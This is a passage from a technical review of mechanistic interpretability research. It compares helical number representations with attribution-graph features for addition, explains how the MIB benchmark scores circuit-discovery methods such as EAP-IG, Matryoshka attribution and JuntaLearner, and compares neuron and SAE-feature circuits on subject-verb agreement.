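Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same 10,000 problems in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started from how the models represent numbers. After the first layer of GPT-J, the activations for the numbers 0 to 360 contain strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, they also contain a direction that grows roughly in a straight line with the number. The team combined these patterns, together with a period of 100, into one formula for the residual stream at the number $a$:

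$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix that the team fitted to the activations. Each period places the numbers on a circle, and the linear term stretches the circles into a helix. The periods complement one another. The circle of period 10 places neighbouring numbers 36° apart, which makes them easy to distinguish, but it places 5, 15 and 95 at the same point. The circle of period 100 places those three far apart, but neighbours are only 3.6° apart.

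Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J relies on this helical structure. Pasting the activation for the right first number into a run with a different first number raised the logit of the right sum by 8.34 at the best layer. Pasting in the helix formula's approximation, which uses only nine numbers per input, raised it by 7.21. An approximation using the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition, although the formula does worse than the nine directions on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

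A model that represents numbers as points on circles can add them by adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, the digit 6 is at 216° and the digit 9 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. Researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helical representations of both numbers to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 use that helix to produce the answer.

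| | Graph of 36 + 59 in Haiku | Helix account in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size of the sum | Features for "near 57" and "near 92" | Straight-line term and period 100 |
| Last digit | Features for numbers and sums with a particular ending | Periods 2, 5 and 10 |
| How the two numbers combine | A feature for each pair of endings | Adding angles |
| Where the structure comes from | One prompt, with features interpreted on many | Patterns across all the numbers at once |

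### Whether both accounts can be true

The two accounts divide the problem in much the same way, into rough size and exact last digit. The search through Llama's neurons also fits the helix. Besides neurons that track the sum's last digit, the team looked for ones that track its remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found clear ones only for 2 and 5, which are also periods of the helix.

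A transcoder can turn a circle into separate features for the same reason that it can make greater-than features narrow. Transcoder feature activations can't be negative, so describing the ten digits by their coordinates on a circle takes four features (right, left, up and down), and eight of the ten digits activate two of them. Giving each digit its own feature takes ten features, but only one is active at a time. Both versions reproduce the activations exactly, so the sparsity penalty favours the ten separate features, even if the model uses the circle. The circle still exists in the directions that the ten features write, but a graph that labels them "ends in 5" and "ends in 6" doesn't show that 5 and 6 are neighbours or that 0 is opposite 5.

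In the five-organisation review, Lindsey and colleagues give addition as their main example of this "shattering". An attribution graph also traces the model's computation on a single prompt, so even if Haiku added angles perfectly, the graph for 36 + 59 would contain only the points for 6, 9 and 5. A researcher has to compare many numbers to see the circle, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did.

Grids of 10,000 problems help by showing when each feature fires, but they don't show how the features are arranged relative to one another. Ameisen and colleagues also studied addition of small numbers directly through the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. They warn that these weights are often harder to interpret than graphs because of interference between features. Hanna and colleagues describe merging several graphs into one mechanism for a task as an unsolved problem.

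A model can build digit-specific features from a helix, so they need not be artefacts. Suppose a unit's input measures how close the sum is to the point for 5 on the circle of period 10. The input is 1 when the sum ends in 5 and about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6. If the unit switches on only above 0.9, it detects sums ending in 5. Similarly, a unit that takes input from the circles for both numbers can respond to a single pair of digits. Its input for 6 and 9 would be 2, while the next-best pairs would reach only 1.81, so a threshold of 1.9 would single out 6 + 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark use helices to model the inputs to individual neurons.

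So the lookup features and the helix can both be real. Researchers still dispute how the middle layers combine the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark take the helix for the sum at the last token as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. But a hundred lookup units, each writing the right point on the circle for the sum, would also produce that helix without adding any angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves note that other researchers found a rival algorithm, "Pizza", in some small transformers trained on a related task.

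The intervention in Haiku can't settle the question either. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changes the answer from 5 to 8, but this would happen whether the model had stored the sum for that pair or calculated it.

The comparison is also indirect, since the graph comes from Haiku and the detailed helix analysis from GPT-J. Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to a shared test case, because Kantamneni and Tegmark report a helix in that model and the neuron study finds last-digit neurons in its chat-tuned version. It could be used to check whether the last-digit neurons read from the helix, and whether the MLPs before them add angles or look up pairs.

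## Benchmark scores for patching and learned-mask methods

The studies of factual recall and addition used different models, prompts and scores, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares patching and learned-mask methods on the same models and prompts. It gives only indirect evidence about attribution graphs, because its circuit baselines all work on the model's own units.

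### How MIB scores a circuit

The part of MIB that tests circuit discovery uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task:

- The John and Mary task, on all four models.
- Addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, on Llama.
- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt contains the answer, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama.
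- ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy part (Gemma and Llama) and a harder one (Llama only).

Most of the gaps have practical causes. GPT-2 Small answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly, so there is little behaviour to explain. Qwen and Gemma split numbers into single digits.

Each prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, which for the John and Mary task is the ABC prompt with three different names. Researchers submit either an importance score for every edge or node, or a set of circuits of prescribed sizes. From the scores, the evaluation code usually builds circuits by keeping the highest-scoring edges up to a share $k$ of all edges in the model, for ten values of $k$ from 0.001 to 1. It then sets every part outside each circuit to its value on the corrupted prompt and computes the faithfulness score $f(C_k)$, using the logit difference as the metric.

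To compare circuits made of different units, MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges and a single dimension of the node's output as a fraction of them:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of output dimensions of node $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of dimensions in the circuit. If a node has 768 output dimensions and the circuit includes 192 of them, each of the node's edges counts as a quarter of an edge.

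Mueller and colleagues argue that faithfulness has served two different goals, finding the parts that help the model answer correctly and finding every part that affects the answer. They use a separate score for each. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

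A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. The code approximates both areas by joining the measured points with straight lines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we measure two methods at only four sizes:

| Share of edges kept | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method P | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, method Q | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

For P, the CPR is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.84. Its distances from 1 are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the CMD is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06. For Q, the CPR is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.26, and the CMD is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.44. Q scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. Its circuit with half the edges has twice the full model's logit difference, which CPR rewards and CMD penalises. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that reduce the logit difference, such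 as the negative name movers.

The team therefore builds CPR circuits from the parts with the highest signed scores and CMD circuits from the parts with the largest absolute scores, so the CMD circuits keep the harmful parts.

Both areas use a linear scale for circuit size, which gives small circuits very little weight. Suppose one method reaches a faithfulness of 1 with 1% of the edges and another needs 10%, and both score 0 at every smaller size on MIB's grid. Their CMDs are about 0.007 and 0.074, so a tenfold difference in circuit size changes the CMD by less than 0.07. A random ranking scores about 0.75.

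### The 2025 baselines

The table below gives results for three of the model and task combinations. Each cell contains the CMD followed by the CPR, and every method used corrupted-prompt values.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, John and Mary | Qwen, John and Mary | Llama, harder ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.74 / 0.25 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | Not run |
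| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.22 / 0.98 |
| EAP-IG, one activation at a time | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.37 / 0.63 |
| Gradient patching of nodes | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.69 / 0.26 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.67 / 0.26 |
| UGS (learned edge mask) | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | Not run |

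EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. Its advantage is clearer on CPR, where it reached 3.20 for Gemma on the John and Mary task. On CMD, several methods are within a few hundredths of one another. For arithmetic on Llama, for example, EAP scored 0.01 and both versions of EAP-IG scored 0.00. EAP beat EAP-IG on the harder ARC questions.

Exact patching measures the effect that EAP and EAP-IG only estimate, but it did not always score best. It came first on GPT-2 Small but scored 0.49 on Qwen, where EAP-IG scored 0.02 (lower is better). The team suggests that they ran it on too few prompts because it is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The direction of patching may also matter, because exact patching tests whether each edge is necessary, while MIB's faithfulness score tests whether the circuit is sufficient.

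UGS keeps an estimate $\theta$ of the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit. During training it gives an edge a random mask value between 0 and 1 with probability $\theta(1-\theta)$, so edges with $\theta$ near 0.5 get random values most often. UGS matched EAP-IG on CMD for the John and Mary task but did worse on the colour questions with Qwen, scoring 0.20 against EAP-IG's 0.08. MIB has no scores for UGS or exact patching on its two largest models, Gemma and Llama, because UGS needed too much memory and exact patching would have taken over a week.

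Node-level circuits scored worse mainly because of how MIB measures size. The smallest circuit in GPT-2 Small may contain only about 32 edges. An attention head in the first layer has about 400 outgoing edges, counting the query, key and value inputs of each later head separately, so adding one would exceed the limit. The team therefore scored nodes one output dimension at a time, but each dimension still counts as a share of all the node's edges, including the useless ones.

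The choice of ablation had a large effect. On GPT-2 Small, EAP scored 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark uses corrupted prompts to test the circuits. This difference is therefore not evidence against mean ablation for someone who wants to explain the whole behaviour.

The results also qualify the finding from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that EAP-IG circuits fail in larger models when researchers simply take the highest-scoring edges. MIB mostly selected edges the same way, yet EAP-IG reached a CMD of 0.01 on the John and Mary task in Llama. Both results can hold because a failure at small circuit sizes barely affects CMD.

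### Matryoshka attribution

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced a learned-mask method that took first place on MIB's public leaderboard in September 2026. Earlier mask methods need a penalty on circuit size and a separately trained mask for each size. The new method trains one score $s_i$ per unit and derives circuits of every size from the same ranking.

Each training step starts by drawing a random budget $k$, the number of units to keep. The method then adds the same constant $c_k$ to every score so that the masks sum to the budget:

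$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A unit with mask $\alpha_i$ outputs $\alpha_i$ times its normal output plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its value on the corrupted prompt. Training raises the scores of units that help preserve the original answer.

For three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives masks of about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask grows with the budget and the units stay in the same order, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

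This also changes the result for the OR gate. Suppose A and B are the two redundant signals and a third unit has no effect. At a budget of 1, the masks for A and B sum to less than 1, so moving weight from the third unit to either of them improves the output. The scores for A and B rise equally and end up above the third unit's score. A sparse mask of a fixed size would keep one of the two signals and drop the other.

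The paper proves a link between this method and integrated gradients. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to an integrated-gradient score minus its average over all units, with the point $t$ along the path weighted by $6t(1-t)$. In the OR gate the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 afterwards, so each signal's weighted integral is

$$\int_0^{1/2} 6t(1-t)\, dt = \frac{1}{2}$$

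EAP-IG gave the same number. The trained method therefore starts from roughly the same scores as an integrated-gradient method, and further training corrects them using runs that partly corrupt many units at once.

On the leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set, the edge-level version of Matryoshka averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. It led by at least 45.9% on every combination of model and task. Arora and colleagues also tuned their own baselines, including exact patching, integrated gradients and RelP. Matryoshka, which is trained on the score itself, beat all of them on average CPR, including RelP with its more accurate estimates of patching effects.

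The tests included a variant of RelP that lets the gradient flow through the attention weights, and AttnLRP, a related method that also passes credit back to queries and keys. Both address a limitation of RelP and attribution graphs, which don't account for changes in attention.

Matryoshka attribution also works on smaller units. The team extended the benchmark with three new settings on Llama, in which the units are MLP neurons, MLP neurons and attention heads, or SAE features of the MLP outputs. Each unit gets a separate score at each token position. The extension also adds subject-verb agreement and more arithmetic tasks. Matryoshka had the highest CPR in every setting.

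### What CPR rewards

The circuits with an average CPR of 5.6 reproduce the model poorly, because they push the logit difference to several times its value in the full model. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. Since $|1 - f|$ is never smaller than $f - 1$, an average CPR of 5.6 implies an average CMD of at least 4.6, which is far worse than that of random edges.

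The training objective probably explains this. Arora and colleagues trained their masks to maximise the logit difference, which has no upper limit. UGS minimises the KL divergence from the full model, so overshoot counts as an error, and its CPR on the John and Mary task is close to 1. Matryoshka's ranking may suit a user who wants the parts that most strongly promote an answer, but it is a poor choice for reproducing the model's behaviour.

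Arora and colleagues themselves point out the problem with CPR and its emphasis on large circuits, and they add a score called compactness. For each circuit size, they measure the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the original answer to the corrupted prompt's answer. They then average these shares on a logarithmic scale of circuit size, so circuits between 0.1% and 1% of the model count as much as circuits between 10% and 100%. Matryoshka's lead shrinks on this measure, where it beats integrated gradients in some settings and is slightly behind in others. Drawing small budgets more often during training puts it ahead but lowers its CPR somewhat.

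The other learned masks also look weaker on compactness. Two of them, trained with a fixed size penalty, did well on CPR but scored lower on compactness than even the plain gradient estimate. Training masks at many sizes helped, but not enough to match Matryoshka.

### Scoring sets of heads

In October 2026, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues proposed a new method and a broader set of scores in *Slaying the Hydra*. The method is intended to deal with the interactions described in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which Vaidyanathan also led. That study examined how the corrupted prompt reorders the John and Mary heads.

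JuntaLearner scores sets of components together. Each attention head has a trainable number that controls how likely it is to be included in a set. At every step, JuntaLearner draws several sets, patches each one with corrupted values, measures how much of the behaviour disappears, and raises the numbers for heads in the sets whose patching removed the most. The sets shrink during training, from 142 heads to 7 on Llama. Large sets reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together, and small sets help separate the important heads from those that happened to be drawn with them.

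In the OR gate, patching a set that contains both A and B reduces the output from 1 to 0, so both signals get credit that neither would get if patched alone.

JuntaLearner can also hold some later components, called witnesses, at their values from the clean run. If a backup head is inactive in the clean run and compensates only when a name mover fails, holding it at its clean value keeps it from masking the name mover's effect. In GPT-2 Small, patching the name movers as a group initially has a smaller effect than patching the backups (0.14 against 0.74). After averaging over different choices of witnesses, the name movers have the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60). Holding B at its clean value doesn't help with the OR gate, because B is already fully on in the clean run.

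Vaidyanathan and colleagues also argue that researchers should measure more than faithfulness. They use two further scores:

- Kill is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the experimenter corrupts the circuit. It equals one minus the completeness score defined earlier.
- Net is the kill score on the target task minus the average damage to other tasks. Suppose that corrupting a circuit removes 90% of the model's ability to complete John and Mary sentences, and on average 50% of its ability on four other tasks. The net score is then 0.4.

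The circuit recognition score (CRS) combines results across circuit sizes by averaging on a logarithmic scale, with every value capped at 1. The cap removes the reward for overshoot. In one example, a curve that recovers the behaviour with very small circuits has a CPR of 0.94, while one that stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the heads and then overshoots has a CPR of 1.01. CMD also scores the late curve slightly better, but CRS scores the early one higher, 0.76 to 0.59.

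The team compared methods on 15 combinations of three models and five tasks, using only attention heads. These are the mean CRS values:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed scores | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, signed scores | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
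| EAP-IG, signed scores | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner scores clearly higher than the gradient estimates but almost the same as patching one head at a time. A version tuned separately for each task and score did better, at 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54. But the team chose those settings because they scored highest, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated.

The results support training on shrinking sets more strongly than pinning witnesses. Training on shrinking sets improved net, kill and faithfulness scores on every model compared with training on single heads throughout. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 Small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the net score but lowered the other two.

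On MIB, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran JuntaLearner once, without tuning, on all 12 combinations (counting addition and subtraction separately) and compared it with Matryoshka's published circuits of heads, MLP layers and input embeddings. Matryoshka had the higher CPR, and its average faithfulness curve rose earlier, which gave it the higher CRS for faithfulness. JuntaLearner had the lower average CMD, about 0.24 compared with Matryoshka's 0.92 (calculated from 1 − CMD totals of 9.1 and 1.0 over the 12 combinations). JuntaLearner also did better on kill and net.

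This pattern arises because each method trains with the same kind of corruption as the score it did best on. Matryoshka corrupts everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness score does, and JuntaLearner corrupts the circuit itself, as the kill score does. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to find parts that can produce a behaviour or parts whose removal would stop it.

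### How far the methods agree on components

Methods with similar scores may still select different parts of the model. Arora and colleagues compared how several methods ranked whole components on MIB, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order. Matryoshka and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly but MLP layers clearly differently. Exact patching, AttnLRP and the mask methods produced rankings close to Matryoshka's.

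This fits the earlier finding that plain gradient estimates fail on MLP outputs. Circuit studies that rely on plain gradients are therefore more reliable for identifying important heads than important MLP layers. This complicates any comparison with attribution graphs, which describe MLP layers in the most detail.

Arora and colleagues found that two ways of computing integrated gradients for internal components strongly agree on MIB. The usual way departs slightly from the correct formula because it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, instead of combining the two at every step. They also found that masks trained separately at different sizes were almost nested, meaning that most units in a smaller circuit also appeared in the larger ones.

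Circuits can also agree because they share a mistake. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG tended to select the same heads for different tasks. On average, its circuits for two tasks shared 28% of their combined heads, compared with 12% for exact patching. Corrupting EAP-IG's heads removed the target behaviour about as well as the best methods on four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. EAP-IG had probably found general-purpose heads that many tasks need.

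Some overlap between tasks is real. In Llama, Matryoshka ranked head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16 highly for subtraction, addition and a task about months, which agrees with earlier work on arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues. A ranking learned on one of these tasks also worked well on the others, and rankings generally transferred better between tasks whose scores were more strongly correlated.

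MIB's private test set gives some indication of how well circuits hold up on new inputs. For the John and Mary task, the private prompts use names and objects absent from the public training and test prompts, and EAP-IG's CMD matched its public test score to two decimals on all four models. On the harder ARC questions, EAP-IG's CMD also stayed at 0.22, but its CPR fell from 0.98 to 0.31, close to that of a random ranking. The cause is unclear, so small differences in CPR on that task deserve little trust.

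These scores are all averages over a dataset. A circuit can have the same average faithfulness on two sets of prompts even if the model relies on different parts of it from one prompt to the next. Attribution graphs can show this variation, but MIB has no score for it.

### Why the scores do not cover attribution graphs

The original MIB tables, the Matryoshka comparison and the JuntaLearner comparison do not include transcoder attribution graphs as baselines. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark separates finding good units from finding the connections between them. They suggest that breaking MLP layers into sparse features first could lead to better circuits. Several practical obstacles make it hard to score a graph.

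MIB requires one ranking for a whole task, while an attribution graph covers one prompt. A researcher could average each feature's influence over the graphs for all prompts, but this would favor broad features over narrow ones that matter a lot on a few prompts, as in the greater-than task. The result would therefore depend partly on the averaging and not only on the graphs.

Features also don't fit MIB's measure of circuit size. The formula uses the output dimensions of a head or MLP layer, but a CLT feature writes to many layers. Measuring size as a share of all features would be simple but would make the test too easy. In Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 Small, about 0.013% of features are active on a given token, while the smallest circuit size MIB measures is 0.1%. A circuit could include every active feature at every token, on both the clean and corrupted prompts, and still be smaller than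 that.

Error nodes raise another problem. If the experimenter leaves them at their clean values, part of the original computation reaches the output even though the circuit's features don't account for it. If the experimenter corrupts them, the circuit loses signal that no feature could supply. In their SAE setting, Arora and colleagues gave each error term its own score and selected error terms for the circuit on the same basis as features. The same rule would work for transcoders, and it would show how much a graph relies on its unexplained parts.

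Frozen attention would probably lower attribution graphs' scores more than anything else. MIB runs the original model, in which heads recompute their attention when earlier parts change. On the John and Mary task, a standard graph would lose points for missing the S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them. A fair test would need either a task in which attention patterns barely matter or a graph that includes attention features.

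The nearest thing to an attribution graph among MIB's baselines is a method called information flow routes. It needs no corrupted prompt and makes no interventions. It gives each edge a share of the receiving node's input, based on how similar the sender's output $a_u$ is to that input $a_v$:

$$\text{importance}(u, v) = \frac{\max\left(\lVert a_v \rVert_1 - \lVert a_u - a_v \rVert_1,\; 0\right)}{\sum_{u'} \max\left(\lVert a_v \rVert_1 - \lVert a_{u'} - a_v \rVert_1,\; 0\right)}$$

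The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. If a node's input is (3, 1) and two senders contribute (3, 0) and (0, 1), the numerators are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, so the senders get shares of 3/4 and 1/4, respectively.

Information flow routes did poorly. On the John and Mary task, their CMD was 0.42 for GPT-2 Small and 0.83 for Llama, and the Llama score was worse than that of random edges. They did better on arithmetic, with a CMD of 0.22. Poor scores are partly to be expected because the method measures contributions on one prompt while the test compares two, so parts that contribute equally on both take up space in the circuit. Attribution graphs would have the same problem, but it should help that they weight each path by its influence on a particular output and distinguish positive from negative contributions.

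The other half of MIB gives some direct evidence on learned features, though not on transcoders. It tests whether a method can find where the model stores a specific piece of information, such as the position of the right answer among the options. The experimenter copies the chosen features from another question's run and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. In the test for the answer's position on the easy ARC questions, a learned selection of ordinary activation dimensions gave the predicted result 63% of the time in Gemma and 69% in Llama, averaged over layers. The same procedure with SAE features reached 54% and 55%. The team concluded that SAE features are no better than the model's own dimensions for this purpose.

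That result does not carry over directly to attribution graphs, because the features came from SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations, and not from transcoders. The extension by Arora and colleagues comes closer, since it applies the same kind of circuit test to neurons and SAE features in one model. Replacing the SAEs with transcoders and ranking by graph influence would give a direct comparison on at least the MLP part of a circuit.

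## Neurons against learned features on subject-verb agreement

Researchers have used a subject-verb agreement benchmark to build circuits from neurons and from SAE features in the same model, with the same prompts and metrics. This comparison gives direct evidence about neurons and SAE features, but only indirect evidence about attribution graphs, whose features come from transcoders.

### Four kinds of sentence

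The benchmark has four types of unfinished sentence, and the model has to continue each one with a verb that matches its subject.

| Type | Prompt | Paired prompt | Right verb for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
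| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

In the last two types, another noun stands between the subject and the verb. In "The athlete that the managers like", the noun nearest to the missing verb is plural, but the right answer is the singular "does", so a model that copied the number of the nearest noun would get it wrong.

The two prompts in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The metric is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms, which equals the logit difference because both probabilities have the same denominator. Researchers find a circuit on 300 pairs and score it on 40 others, using the faithfulness and completeness formulas with mean ablation. Mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so a circuit mainly has to supply the subject's grammatical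 number.

### Circuits made of SAE features

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector $x$ from a few active features:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Including $\epsilon$ makes the sum equal $x$ exactly, so researchers can treat the features and the error as parts of the model without changing its output.

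*Sparse Feature Circuits* uses learned features as units for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. It estimates the effect of patching each feature and each error term using integrated gradients with ten steps, because the plain gradient underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. It keeps every node whose score exceeds a threshold and estimates edges in a similar way. The method combines the contrast pairs and scores of a patching method with learned features like those in an attribution graph.

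Explaining subject-verb agreement seemed to take far fewer features than neurons. In Pythia-70M, 100 feature nodes explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. In Gemma-2-2B, 500 feature nodes explained most of it, while it took about 50,000 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few feature nodes was also enough to eliminate the behaviour, compared with hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

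Error nodes account for some of this. An error node counts as one unit but contains a whole vector, and the team acknowledges that it can't be fairly compared with a single neuron. When they removed the residual stream's error nodes, the circuits lost much of their performance. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less.

The circuits that the team interpreted explain much less of the behaviour. For agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold to leave circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. In both models, some features detect the subject's grammatical number and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the clause begins and ends, and help carry the number information to the clause's last word.

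### A stronger neuron baseline

"Neuron" can mean two different things in an MLP layer. The layer first computes a list of activations $h$, applying a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and then multiplies the list by a matrix to produce its output:

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\, h$$

Neurons in the usual sense are the entries of $h$. *Sparse Feature Circuits* used the word more loosely, for any coordinate of an activation vector, including the coordinates of $m$.

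Choosing entries of $h$ or coordinates of $m$ as the units of a circuit can greatly change its size. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 and writes 0.5 to each of four output coordinates per unit of activation, so that $m$ is (1, 1, 1, 1). If later layers read the sum of the four, a circuit can carry the signal with one entry of $h$ or four coordinates of $m$. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron can write to 4,096 coordinates.

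*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares circuits made of MLP activations, MLP outputs and SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE features come from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. The team scored units using integrated gradients with ten backward passes and kept the highest-scoring ones. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The paper suggests that the nonlinear function favors keeping separate signals in separate neurons, whereas nothing ties a signal to one output coordinate.

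Activation scores were more widely spread than MLP output scores and had more outliers, so fewer units added up to the same total effect. The top-scoring activations came from layers throughout the model, while the top-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

The team found a similar factor of about 100 in Gemma-2-2B. The ratio of neurons to feature nodes in *Sparse Feature Circuits* is also 100, with 50,000 neurons and 500 feature nodes. The match is partly a coincidence, since the earlier circuits also included attention outputs and the residual stream and counted error nodes. But it suggests that much of the apparent advantage of features came from comparing them with the wrong neurons.

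### One backward pass instead of ten

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP, which needs one backward pass, closed the gap. About 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is less than 0.05% of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position.

RelP improved the SAE circuits for MLP outputs only slightly and did not improve those for the residual stream. A researcher who used only integrated gradients would conclude that feature circuits are sparser than neuron circuits, while one who used RelP would conclude that the two are about equally sparse.

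The final test ablates only MLP neurons in the original model, so attention heads still run and can change where they attend in response. Information about the subject has to pass through attention heads to reach the verb's position, so the 200 neurons are not a complete circuit. Neither are the MLP features they are compared with, so leaving out the heads affects the absolute circuit sizes more than the comparison.

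The team repeated the experiment without contrast pairs, using a zero baseline, which is closer to circuit tracing. MLP activations now gave considerably smaller circuits than any other unit, including SAE features, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The result also held when the evaluation used zero ablation. The metric still compares the right verb with the wrong one, so the researcher has to know the alternative answer in advance.

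The results for Gemma 2 were similar but a little weaker. In the 2B and 9B models, circuits of MLP activations approached the performance of SAE circuits. Using SAEs with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference in the 2B model.

### Testing the edges

To test edges, the team took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections on each example. They weighted the edge from neuron $s$ to neuron $t$ by its share of the target's activation $v_t$, multiplied by the target's own score:

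$$\text{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{RelP}_{s \to t}}{v_t}\, \text{RelP}_t$$

If the source supplies 2 of the target's 5 units of activation, and the target contributes 0.5 to the logit difference, the flow is 0.2.

The best version scored each edge by its direct effect. It reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, which the paper describes as 10% of the candidates, although it would be 20% if there were 500,000 candidates. It beat both integrated gradients and the version of RelP that measures total effects. Measuring total effects probably wastes edges, because if A affects C only through B, a total-effect method adds an edge from A to C that duplicates the path through B.

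This supports using direct effects in attribution graphs. However, the test removes a neuron only when it has lost all its incoming edges or all its outgoing ones, and then ablates the whole neuron. It shows that the edge weights lead to a good set of neurons, but not that the signal travels along the chosen edges. Edge-level patching, as in ACDC and Edge Pruning, tests the edges more directly.

### What the result means for attribution graphs

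RelP scores neurons in nearly the same way that circuit tracing scores learned features. Its success on subject-verb agreement suggests that the scoring method, not just the features, helps make circuits compact and faithful.

Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons, but they selected the neurons by how active they were. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that Ameisen and colleagues never ran the same gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of features. That experiment would show how much the features add. The Dallas study in Llama is only a partial substitute, since it looked for categories the transcoder graph had already revealed.

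The benchmark doesn't settle the matter, because SAEs differ from CLTs in ways that could affect circuits. An SAE leaves the MLP layer in place, so the effect of one SAE feature on another still passes through that nonlinear layer. One CLT feature can also cover several layers, so CLT graphs might be smaller than any circuit of neurons or SAE features.

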